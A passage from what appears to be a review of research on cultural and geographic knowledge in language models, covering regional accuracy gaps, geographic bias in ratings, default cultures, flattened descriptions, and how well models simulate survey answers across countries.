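where b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability in that language on that type of question. Their measure of knowledge access is the change in θ from English to the local language on cultural questions, minus the same change on general ones.

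For Telugu and Nepali, the average change was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones. A model with an even chance of answering correctly in English would fall to 23% on a general question but only to 43% on a cultural one. The difference between the two changes, 0.95 in favour of the local language, is the measure of knowledge access. This measure favoured the local language in 98% of combinations of model and language, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor command of a language often hides cultural knowledge.

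Translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions were translated from English and the cultural questions into English, so translation may have made the general questions harder in the local language and the cultural questions harder in English. Both effects push the measure in the same direction. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The study also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and these are the models most likely to lack the knowledge altogether.

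Studies that compare plain scores often find that models do better in English. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) found that models expressed everyday cultural knowledge most effectively in English, although other languages sometimes captured local nuances. *Do You Know About My Nation?* found that a nation's own language was often not the best language for asking about it. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that changing the language of a question changes which culture a model draws on. These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a plain score depends on both the model's access to knowledge and its command of the language.

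English-centred processing may well account for part of the explicit-implicit gap, but none of these studies changed that processing to test whether cultural answers improved. It also cannot fully explain unexpressed knowledge. In the main mythology results, the models failed most questions even though the questions were in English and named the tradition.

### Diagnosing a wrong answer

The following checks narrow down why the model in the earlier example advises an Indonesian host to open a present right away. Only the fourth requires access to hidden states, and all of them are more reliable when run on a set of similar questions than on one.

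1. Name the country, remove any claim about the custom from the prompt, and ask in several wordings. If the answers become right, the model probably had the knowledge and lacked a cue. Include countries where hosts do open presents at once, so that a model that always recommends waiting does not pass.
2. Ask in both English and Indonesian, and add questions whose answers are the same everywhere. If the model fails those in Indonesian as well, its command of the language is at least part of the problem.
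3. Let the model reason before it answers. Separately, offer it several plausible Indonesian customs to choose from. Consistent success on either suggests that it had stored the custom but could not recall it directly.
4. Train a probe to read the custom and not the country, and test it on countries left out of its training. Compare its accuracy with guesses based on region alone. If it does better, and steering along the same direction changes the advice, the model holds the information and can use it. A failed probe settles nothing.
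5. State the correct custom in the prompt. If the model now gives good advice and every earlier check failed, missing knowledge is the most likely cause, especially if the custom is rare in the training data. If the advice is still wrong, the model has trouble applying the custom, and teaching it the fact would not be enough.

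## Testing what users receive

Researchers compare a model's answers about many places to find out whether people who ask about Indonesia or Algeria generally get worse answers than people who ask about Spain. They test whether the model gets facts right, whether it knows everyday customs, which country it assumes when nobody names one, and how varied its descriptions of people are. Checks on one question about Indonesian presents can show why a model gave a wrong answer, but not whether its answers about Indonesia are generally worse.

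### Facts by region

*ListQA* has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. The score combines precision P, the share of a model's items that are right, with recall R, the share of the right items that it lists:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has four right answers and a model lists five items, three of them right, then precision (P) is 0.6, recall (R) is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0% and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0%. When the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, Gemma's score rose to 80.5% and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 34.6% to 84.7%. Most of the errors therefore came from failing to recall the facts, not from difficulty arranging them.

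The models scored lowest on African and Asian subjects and highest on North and South American ones. But 78% of the questions are about the United States, which leaves about 2,000 for all other countries. The questions also cover different subjects for different regions, so some of the gap may come from harder questions.

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2025) used a more practical task. Models had to reconstruct a stretch removed from the GPS record of a real journey, using a written description of the surrounding roads. The score measures how much of the real and reconstructed routes lies within 10 metres of each other. GPT-4.1 scored 63.3%, close to Google Maps' 65.0%. The seven models tested generally did worse in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. For Llama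 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models, scores in Africa and North America differed by as much as 50%.

Truong and colleagues attribute the differences between regions to uneven training data, but the journeys also differed. The African ones came from Kenya and the Serengeti, and the North American ones from five large cities. Models did worse on walks and hikes than on drives, so a region with more walks and hikes in the test set would score lower even if the models knew it equally well. Some regional samples are tiny. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan, but the test set contains only three journeys from Bhutan.

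A fairer comparison would use the same questions for every country. Answers to the earlier questions about time and place showed no clear regional pattern, but tests with WorldBench, a 2024 dataset, found less accurate answers about poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan Africa. The size of a regional gap evidently depends on the kind of fact.

### Ratings of places and their residents

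A pattern in a model's answers about places can reveal a bias even when the questions have no right answer. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had five models rate 2,000 locations from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and nearby places. The models ranked the locations fairly accurately by measurable properties such as temperature and population density. They then rated the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. Those ratings tended to be higher in places with higher infant survival rates, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living standards.

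Their bias score is

B = ρ × MAD × a²

where ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers every question, its ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with infant survival, and they typically differ from their mean by one point. It scores 0.6. If it refused half the questions, it would score 0.15, and if its ratings differed by only 0.05 points, it would score 0.03.

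A model can have a low bias score and still rank places in a biased order. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.01 for morality because it gave nearly every place the same rating. Manvi and colleagues then used the probabilities behind each rating to calculate an expected value with more decimal places, and the correlation between the ratings and infant survival rose from 0.10 to 0.55.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, repeated the test on six newer decision models, which output probabilities for a set of labels instead of text. Four are open-weight and based on Qwen and Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and two, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, are closed. All six rated poorer places lower on all five traits. On intelligence, three were more biased than Gemini Pro, the most biased of the 2024 models.

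GPT-6 Luna's score for intelligence ratings was near zero because it rated almost every place about 5.0 and refused 8.8% of the questions. The small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. Someone reading a single rating would hardly notice them, but a company that sorted places by the model's output would get a biased list.

When the prompt named a place, the four open-weight models' estimates of infant mortality correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 with the real figures, so this bias is not a sign of coarse representation. The models can distinguish rich places from poor ones very well, but this distinction also affects their ratings of people's character.

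Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, audited closed models on a much larger scale. Between March and May 2025 they sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and told it to pick one. They used 311 comparisons of this kind, covering 197 countries as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States. They asked about each pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times.

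The model ranked France first for both artistic people and good bread. It ranked much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula low on both, despite local bread traditions such as Sudanese kisra. When asked where people are smarter, it placed high-income countries in the top group and most African countries in the bottom group, with Chad last. It most often refused or answered inconsistently when asked for insulting comparisons, such as which people are uglier or more stupid.

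Kerche and colleagues attribute the low rankings partly to a shortage of accessible text about these places. That is plausible, but they could not examine the model's training data or internal states. The rankings also give only the order of countries, not how strongly the model prefers one to another. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presents the result as a finding about ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's users can get a more cautious reply. When the researchers asked ChatGPT itself an open question about the best country, it listed several criteria and countries, but all the countries were high-income and most were Western.

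### Everyday customs

For *BLEnD*, Myung and colleagues collected answers to questions such as what preschool children usually have as a snack. Five people from each country or region answered every question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. These are the average scores of 16 models in 2024, with each question in the local language:

| Country or region | Language | Average score |
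|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2% |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1% |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8% |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2% |

The Ethiopian score reflects the models' poor Amharic as well as their poor knowledge of Ethiopia, since models did better when asked in English about cultures whose languages have little training text. Language can't explain everything, though, because GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when both sets of questions were in Korean. That gap is less certain than the others because Myung and colleagues had trouble finding North Koreans to answer the questions.

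The scores are too old to describe current models. A more recent test is CultureLens, the set of 9,261 scenarios that includes the Indonesian birthday present. Arif and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes each country's social customs. The tested models either chose between two options or wrote their own advice. Two other language models then judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom, without seeing what the prompt had said about that custom. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time.

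Each cell below gives the percentage of fitting answers with two options, then the percentage in free writing.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Country and true custom | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| Country and false custom | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

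When only the country was named, models scored 13 to 21 points lower in free writing than when choosing between two options. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model can get half the two-option questions right by guessing, while written advice that only partly fit earned no credit. But most users ask for advice without supplying two options, so multiple-choice scores overstate how often they will get a fitting answer.

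Stating the true custom raised accuracy on free answers above 92% in all three models. The models can evidently apply a custom once it is stated, so most of their errors when given only the country come from missing or unexpressed knowledge.

### When the prompt contains a false custom

A false claim about the custom lowered the share of free answers that fitted the documented custom by 32 to 47 percentage points, compared with naming only the country. As described earlier, such a claim usually overrides knowledge the model has. Arif and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the claim is presented, again measuring the percentage of free answers that still fitted the custom.

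| Presentation of the false claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Attributed to hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen-3.5-27B seems much more resistant to false claims than the other models, unless the claim comes with a source. In systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt, an error in a travel guide could therefore do more harm than one from a user. Naming the country did not help the models spot the error either. Llama and Gemma gave fitting answers 9 to 11 points less often when the prompt included both the country's name and the false claim than when it included only the claim.

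Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on selected examples. Training on prompts that only named a country improved answers to those prompts but made the models even more likely to follow false claims. When the researchers added examples that corrected false claims, 85 to 93% of answers fitted the custom despite a false claim. The result also held for eight countries left out of training, so the models had learned a general way of treating claims, not just facts about particular countries.

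Despite this gain, the share of fitting answers fell 5 to 7 points below the original models' level when the claim was true. A Thai user who accurately describes a custom at home would be somewhat more likely to receive advice that contradicts it. When only the country was named, every model still gave fitting answers less than 79% of the time.

### The country a model assumes

CultureLens also measures which culture models default to when a prompt names no country. Without a named country, free answers fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this advantage to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Users elsewhere can therefore remove much of the disadvantage by saying where they are, but many won't think to do so.

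The hidden states show a similar default. Arif and colleagues compared each model's state just before its answer with and without the country's name, and measured the relative shift:

shift = ‖h_country − h_none‖ / ‖h_none‖

A small shift means that naming the country changed little. Of the 75 countries, the United States produced the smallest shift in all three models, including Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. Every prompt was in English, so a test in Chinese might give a different default.

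Naming a country improved the fit of answers more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. These correlations don't establish that larger shifts cause better answers, because the researchers did not vary the size of the shift to see whether answers changed with it. The shift also measures distance from the default, not how detailed the model's representation of a country is. The name "Algeria" could move the state a long way towards a single vague idea of North Africa.

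In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for defaults in shorter texts. They had models complete sentences such as "My neighbor is probably wearing", with and without a nationality, and checked which countries' items appeared when the prompt named none. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B most often produced items they associated with Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. But many items are not distinctive. Mistral-7B associated swimming with 46 nationalities, for example, so a completion that mentions swimming is weak evidence of any default.

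### How alike a model makes people sound

A model can be accurate about a culture and still describe everyone in it the same way. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this flattening of some groups "homogeneity bias". It cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people included references to kung fu, and a 2024 study that found more uniform descriptions of subordinate racial groups than of dominant ones.

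The simplest measure is to generate many answers and count the distinct items in them, such as dishes. Another is to turn each text into a list of numbers v that represents its meaning, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of n texts:

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

A higher S means the texts are more alike. The two measures can disagree. For example, fifty stories about a family dinner may mention fifty different dishes but have the same plot.

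For *CULTURE-GEN*, Li and colleagues used GPT-4, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B to generate 100 completions for each of 110 countries and regions on eight topics. They counted the distinct foods, songs, clothes and other items each model associated with each country, and found large differences between regions. They also counted signs that a model treated a culture as foreign. On clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's completions for African-Islamic countries and several groups of Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name. Models also explained some items in brackets, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)" in a completion about an Algerian neighbour, as though the reader were not Algerian.

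If scarce training text causes uniform descriptions, countries mentioned more often should have more distinct items. The researchers tested this by counting documents that mentioned both a culture and a topic in a public reconstruction of Llama's training data. They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, the share of country pairs ranked in the same order by both counts minus the share ranked in the opposite order. For Mistral-7B, τ was 0.35 on exercise routines and 0.33 on food, as predicted. For Llama-2-13B it was negative on all eight topics, with a low of −0.30, and for GPT-4 it was negative on seven.

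Li and colleagues suggest that a correction they applied only to Mistral-7B may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, these results do not support a general rule that more text leads to more varied descriptions.

### When sampling creates the difference

Some apparent uniformity can come from how researchers sample a model's answers. *CULTURE-GEN* used a common setting called top-p, with a value of 0.95. At each step, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

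Suppose, to simplify, that each dish is a single token. Asked about Spanish dinners, a model gives ten dishes a 10% chance each. Asked about Algerian dinners, it gives couscous 96% and divides the other 4% among many rare dishes. With the cutoff, 100 samples will almost certainly contain all ten Spanish dishes but only one Algerian dish. Without it, they would contain about five Algerian dishes. The difference between the countries is real, since the model gives couscous such a high probability, but the cutoff exaggerates it.

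The counting method can add to the difference. Li and colleagues discarded phrases such as "traditional Albanian music" because they name no particular item, so a country that often gets such vague completions has fewer of its 100 completions left to count. Vagueness is worth measuring, but it is a different problem from repeating the same item.

To separate these effects, researchers should repeat the test with several sampling settings and compare equal numbers of usable answers. With open-weight models, they can also examine the probabilities directly, without sampling. If the answers about Algerian dinners remain less varied under all these conditions, sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. Researchers would still need to compare the answers with what people eat, because populations differ in how varied their dinners are.

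### Which internal measures affect answers

The evidence that links internal measures to answers is a mixture of experiments and correlations:

| Internal measure or change | Models | Relation to answers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or erasing a false custom | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-3.5-27B | Fitting answers mostly return if the model knew the custom | Causal |
| Switching off culture-general neurons | Six models, 8 to 27 billion parameters | Accuracy on everyday culture falls sharply | Causal |
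| Removing ten top cultural features | Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy on cultural questions falls close to guessing | Causal, but the features may not be purely cultural |
| Size of the shift when the prompt names a country | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-3.5-27B | Larger shifts go with larger gains in fitting answers | Correlation |
| Probe reading the state before the answer | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-3.5-27B | Predicts whether the model will follow a false custom | Correlation |

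The evidence on false customs is the most detailed. Blocking the claim only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B had 73% of the effect of blocking it in all 32 layers. In Gemma-3-12B, blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 had 86% of the full effect. Arif and colleagues could not use the same method on Qwen-3.5-27B, so they overwrote the claim's hidden states. This raised the share of fitting answers from 53.3% to 93.4% on questions Qwen had answered correctly from the country alone. A true custom took effect at the same layers as a false one, which suggests the models process both in the same way.

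None of these experiments changed how finely a model distinguishes two places, so they do not show that coarse internal states cause flattened answers. A direct test could use the Algerian cities of Oran and Constantine. Researchers would find the directions that separate them in an open-weight model, remove those directions, and ask questions whose answers differ between the two cities. If the answers became more alike while answers about other places stayed the same, the model must have been using that distinction. If nothing changed, the model may have been using other information to distinguish the cities, or may not have been distinguishing them at all.

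## Asking a model for a population's values

Value elicitation means asking a model survey questions about values, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable. Unlike a question about a custom in Oran or Constantine, such a question has no answer that researchers can look up, only a spread of opinions across a population. Some researchers want to know which values the model expresses by default, when the prompt names no country. Others want it to simulate how people in a particular country would answer, as a cheap substitute for a survey. A model could express American values by default and still predict Jordanian answers well, so a result on one task is weak evidence about the other.

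The wording of the prompt determines whether a model tailors its answer to a user, adopts a persona or predicts what someone would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 countries. With no country named, GPT-5.4's answers were about 0.34 away from people's on a scale from 0 to 1. Saying that the user came from the country reduced this distance by 0.007. Telling the model to answer as if it came from there reduced it by 0.031, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer reduced it by 0.073. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude improved by about 0.02 with each of the three prompts. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer per question, which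 cannot match a divided population.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Most of these studies take their questions and human answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The researcher gives the model a short profile of a person, such as a young woman from Jordan, followed by a question with lettered options. The researcher can get a distribution of answers by asking many times, or by reading the probability of each letter from a single run if the model's token probabilities are available.

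Suppose a survey asks how justifiable abortion is on a five-point scale. The answers below are invented.

| | 1 (never) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (always) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 |

The model's answers have the same average as the population's, but they cluster near the middle, while the country is deeply divided. The standard deviation of the model's answers is 0.45, which is only 24% of the population's 1.84.

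A common measure that detects the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ is the share of model answers that are option i, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example it is 0.8. It ignores the order of the options, so if everyone chose 1, a model that always chose 2 would get the same divergence as one that always chose 5. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, which is 1.6 points in the example.

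A model could match a population's answers to each question and still get the correlations between answers wrong. For instance, its simulated religious respondents might be no more opposed to abortion than the others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a representative simulation must also preserve these correlations.

### Early results

The first studies mostly examined the values models express by default. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarise three of them. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that a model's answers to international survey questions were closer to some national populations' answers than to others', and that naming a country changed the model's answers but did not align them with that country's. Atari and colleagues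 (2023) found that models' answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten survey questions to two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

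The models in those studies are obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the mapping in 2026 with twelve models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. All ten models that answered enough questions, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. This agrees with the Anglophone default that other researchers found in models' advice.

### Accuracy in 59 countries

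The most detailed comparison of simulated populations is by Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They define representational equality as simulating different populations with similar accuracy, whether or not those populations hold similar values. They tested nine older open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 160 World Values Survey questions and 59 countries. Each profile combined a country with two of four traits (gender, age, education and income), which gave 2,420 groups with more than ten respondents each.

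Accuracy was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over a country's groups and eleven subject areas. To measure inequality, they divided the standard deviation of the countries' accuracies by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Average accuracy | Coefficient of variation | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
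| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 4.9% | 0.140 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 2.9% | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 4.5% | 0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 3.6% | 0.101 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 4.5% | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 5.5% | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 4.5% | 0.102 |

GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model, but its accuracy was far from the most even. Llama 3 did not improve with size. The larger Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version but less even. Similarly, larger Pythia models located places more accurately but less evenly.

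The models generally did best on Australia, North America and Europe, and worse on Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy was higher for countries with higher GDP per person, more internet use, more innovation and better-rated governments. It was also higher for countries where people score as more individualistic, more indulgent and less accepting of unequal power. These traits tend to occur together, so the correlations cannot show which ones matter, or whether they all reflect the amount of training text.

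An average score of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds. By the formula above, a model that split its answers evenly on a two-option question would score 0.85 for a country where 90% of people chose one option. Sample sizes may also exaggerate the gap slightly. The survey had 4,018 respondents in Canada but about 1,200 each in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan, and smaller samples give noisier human distributions that no model could match. Still, Jian and colleagues also found uneven accuracy with a different survey in 20 countries. Neither Spain nor Algeria is among the 59.

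### What made the simulations better

Jian and colleagues tested eight of the models with prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, for 27 countries where one of those languages or English is a main language. Accuracy usually rose, but not for the Llama 3 models in Arabic-speaking countries. Four models stayed about as even in accuracy across countries or became more even, while the other four became less even because their gains went mainly to particular language groups.

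The largest change they describe concerns Jordan. When the survey made people choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English to answer as a Jordanian, but gave security 79.2% when asked in Arabic. The English prompt also named Jordan, so the model seems to contain relevant information that its English answer did not reflect.

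Telling each model how the same group had answered three related questions helped more consistently. When the researchers chose those questions by simple word matching, GLM-4-9B's accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its coefficient of variation fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.628 to 0.711. But when Qwen2.5-7B first expanded the question in its own words to guide the search, its coefficient of variation rose from 4.5% to 7.2%. Either way, the method requires real survey answers from the group, so it can only extend an existing survey.

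Further training produced smaller or less reliable gains. Versions of Llama-2-7B trained further in one of six languages became more accurate on average for speakers of that language, but the Arabic version's change in accuracy ranged from a 1.2% loss for Jordan to a 3.4% gain for Morocco. Training on preferences, in which people or GPT models had marked the better of two replies, usually improved neither accuracy nor equality. Preferences marked by people generally reduced accuracy less than those marked by GPT models.

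### From a coarse concept to a wrong survey answer

If a model has only a vague concept of Jordan, it has to fill in Jordanians' opinions from somewhere else. It might use its default culture, an average for the Middle East, or a stereotype, such as that Jordanians are religious and therefore conservative about everything. Each would produce different errors, and models' answers show some evidence of all three.

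GLM-4-9B seems to fall back on its default answers when simulating Iraqis. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model predicted about 40% for both. Across all the questions, its Iraqi answers were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' more than half the time. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the United States. It could also reflect uncertainty, because a model that spreads its answers over several options will usually be closer to whichever population is more divided.

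Wang's results are consistent with models relying on a broad assumption about each country. Wang used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to simulate answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. With only age, gender and birth year in the profile, the median correlation between Qwen's simulated country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but further details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement. Predictions for individuals were almost useless in every version. Averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries gave more accurate country averages than either model did, so a model with only regional averages to draw on could have done at least as well on this test.

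Stereotypes may explain which questions models answered best in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. Naming a country improved answers about religion most and answers about trust in institutions much less. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated institutional trust in India and missed the high level of trust in China. Answers improved most for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. As with the shifts in hidden states, a large change may show only that a country is far from the model's default, not that the model represents it in detail.

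None of these studies tests the whole path from coarse hidden states to survey errors. The closest evidence comes from Arif and colleagues, who compared the distances between 43 countries in each model's hidden states with the distances between those countries' World Values Survey answers. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 for Qwen-3.5-27B. The models' internal arrangement of countries therefore partly follows real differences in values, but the researchers then measured advice about customs, not simulated survey answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) reports steering three open models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Steering along one axis also changed answers on the other. This shows that hidden states influence the values a model expresses, but the study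 did not examine granularity.

A direct test would measure how well a model's hidden states separate each country from its neighbours, then check whether the model's survey answers for poorly separated countries have larger errors towards those neighbours' answers. Researchers could then remove the hidden-state directions that separate Jordan from Egypt, as in the test suggested for Oran and Constantine.

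### Answers that change with the wording

All of this assumes that a model's survey answers are stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that they often are not. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between the countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

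They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o produced a ranking when it had to prefer one country's people, but when it was also given the option of expressing no preference, it chose that option in every comparison. GPT-4o may have no such ranking, or the neutral option may have let it hide one, as GPT-4 Turbo's nearly identical ratings of places did.

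Khan and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the real national answers as the real national answers were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Part of the gap probably arises because the comparison uses national averages, which tend to lie near the middle of the scale. One real German's answers would also be far from the German average.

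Other results suggest that researchers can identify and control some causes of the instability. When Jian and colleagues described the simulated person in five formats, average accuracy varied by less than 1.3%, although they averaged over many questions and did not rearrange the options. Wang found that models ranked countries in reverse order on some questions when the prompt gave a scale only as numbers. Labelling the two ends of the scale in words stopped this.

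Nguyen and Ahmad propose measuring the noise for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of answers across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. The denominator is the standard deviation between the twelve models' average answers. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

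This ratio can be high because the models agree closely, which makes its denominator small. It therefore measures whether a question can tell models apart, which is narrower than whether a model's answer is stable. It also leaves out refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the most useful for distinguishing cultures.

### Simulated people who are too alike

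Simulated survey responses can flatten a group even when their average is right. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied flattening and a related problem they call misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then collected 100 answers per group from each of Llama-2-7B, Wizard Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

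When asked to describe life as a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they apply six overlapping measures to each of four models. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is an outsider's idea of what such a person would say.

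The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Recent evidence points to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, as the source of flattening. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models with World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries on six questions. Before these stages, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 70B's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After the first stage, it was 0.59 times the human value, while the share of individual answers the model predicted correctly rose by only 0.9 percentage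 points. Wang and colleagues instead attribute flattening to training that rewards the likeliest text. But a model learning to predict text does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so this training does not by itself favour a single opinion.

Among finished models, GPT-4o kept 58% of the human spread, Claude Opus 4 kept 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 87%. Some loss is normal when a model gives its best guess for each person, because best guesses vary less than people do. However, more random sampling barely restored the spread in the two models on which Ziaei tried it. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on survey answers, kept only 11% of the spread for Nigeria.

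Accuracy scores can reward this flattening. GPT-4o predicted 52.8% of individual answers correctly, but giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%.

### What an elicitation report should state

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results. Anyone relying on elicited values for research or policy should also expect a report to state the following:

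- Whether the model expressed its own defaults, adapted to a user, played a person or predicted someone's answer, with the exact prompt and its language.
- The model's version, the date, and whether the answers came from repeated runs or from probabilities.
- How far the results moved under at least one other prompt tone, order of options and scale format. Researchers should choose these before seeing any answers.
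- Refusals for each question and country. Counting a refusal as a neutral answer would make the model look moderate.
- Results for each country, including the full distribution and its spread. For claims about types of people, the report also needs the correlations between answers.
- The age and size of the human sample, and how the model compares with simple alternatives such as an older survey or an average of neighbouring countries.

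If a country has no recent survey, the report should say that nobody has checked the simulation there. Good results for neighbouring countries are weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because a model that applies a regional average would produce them too.

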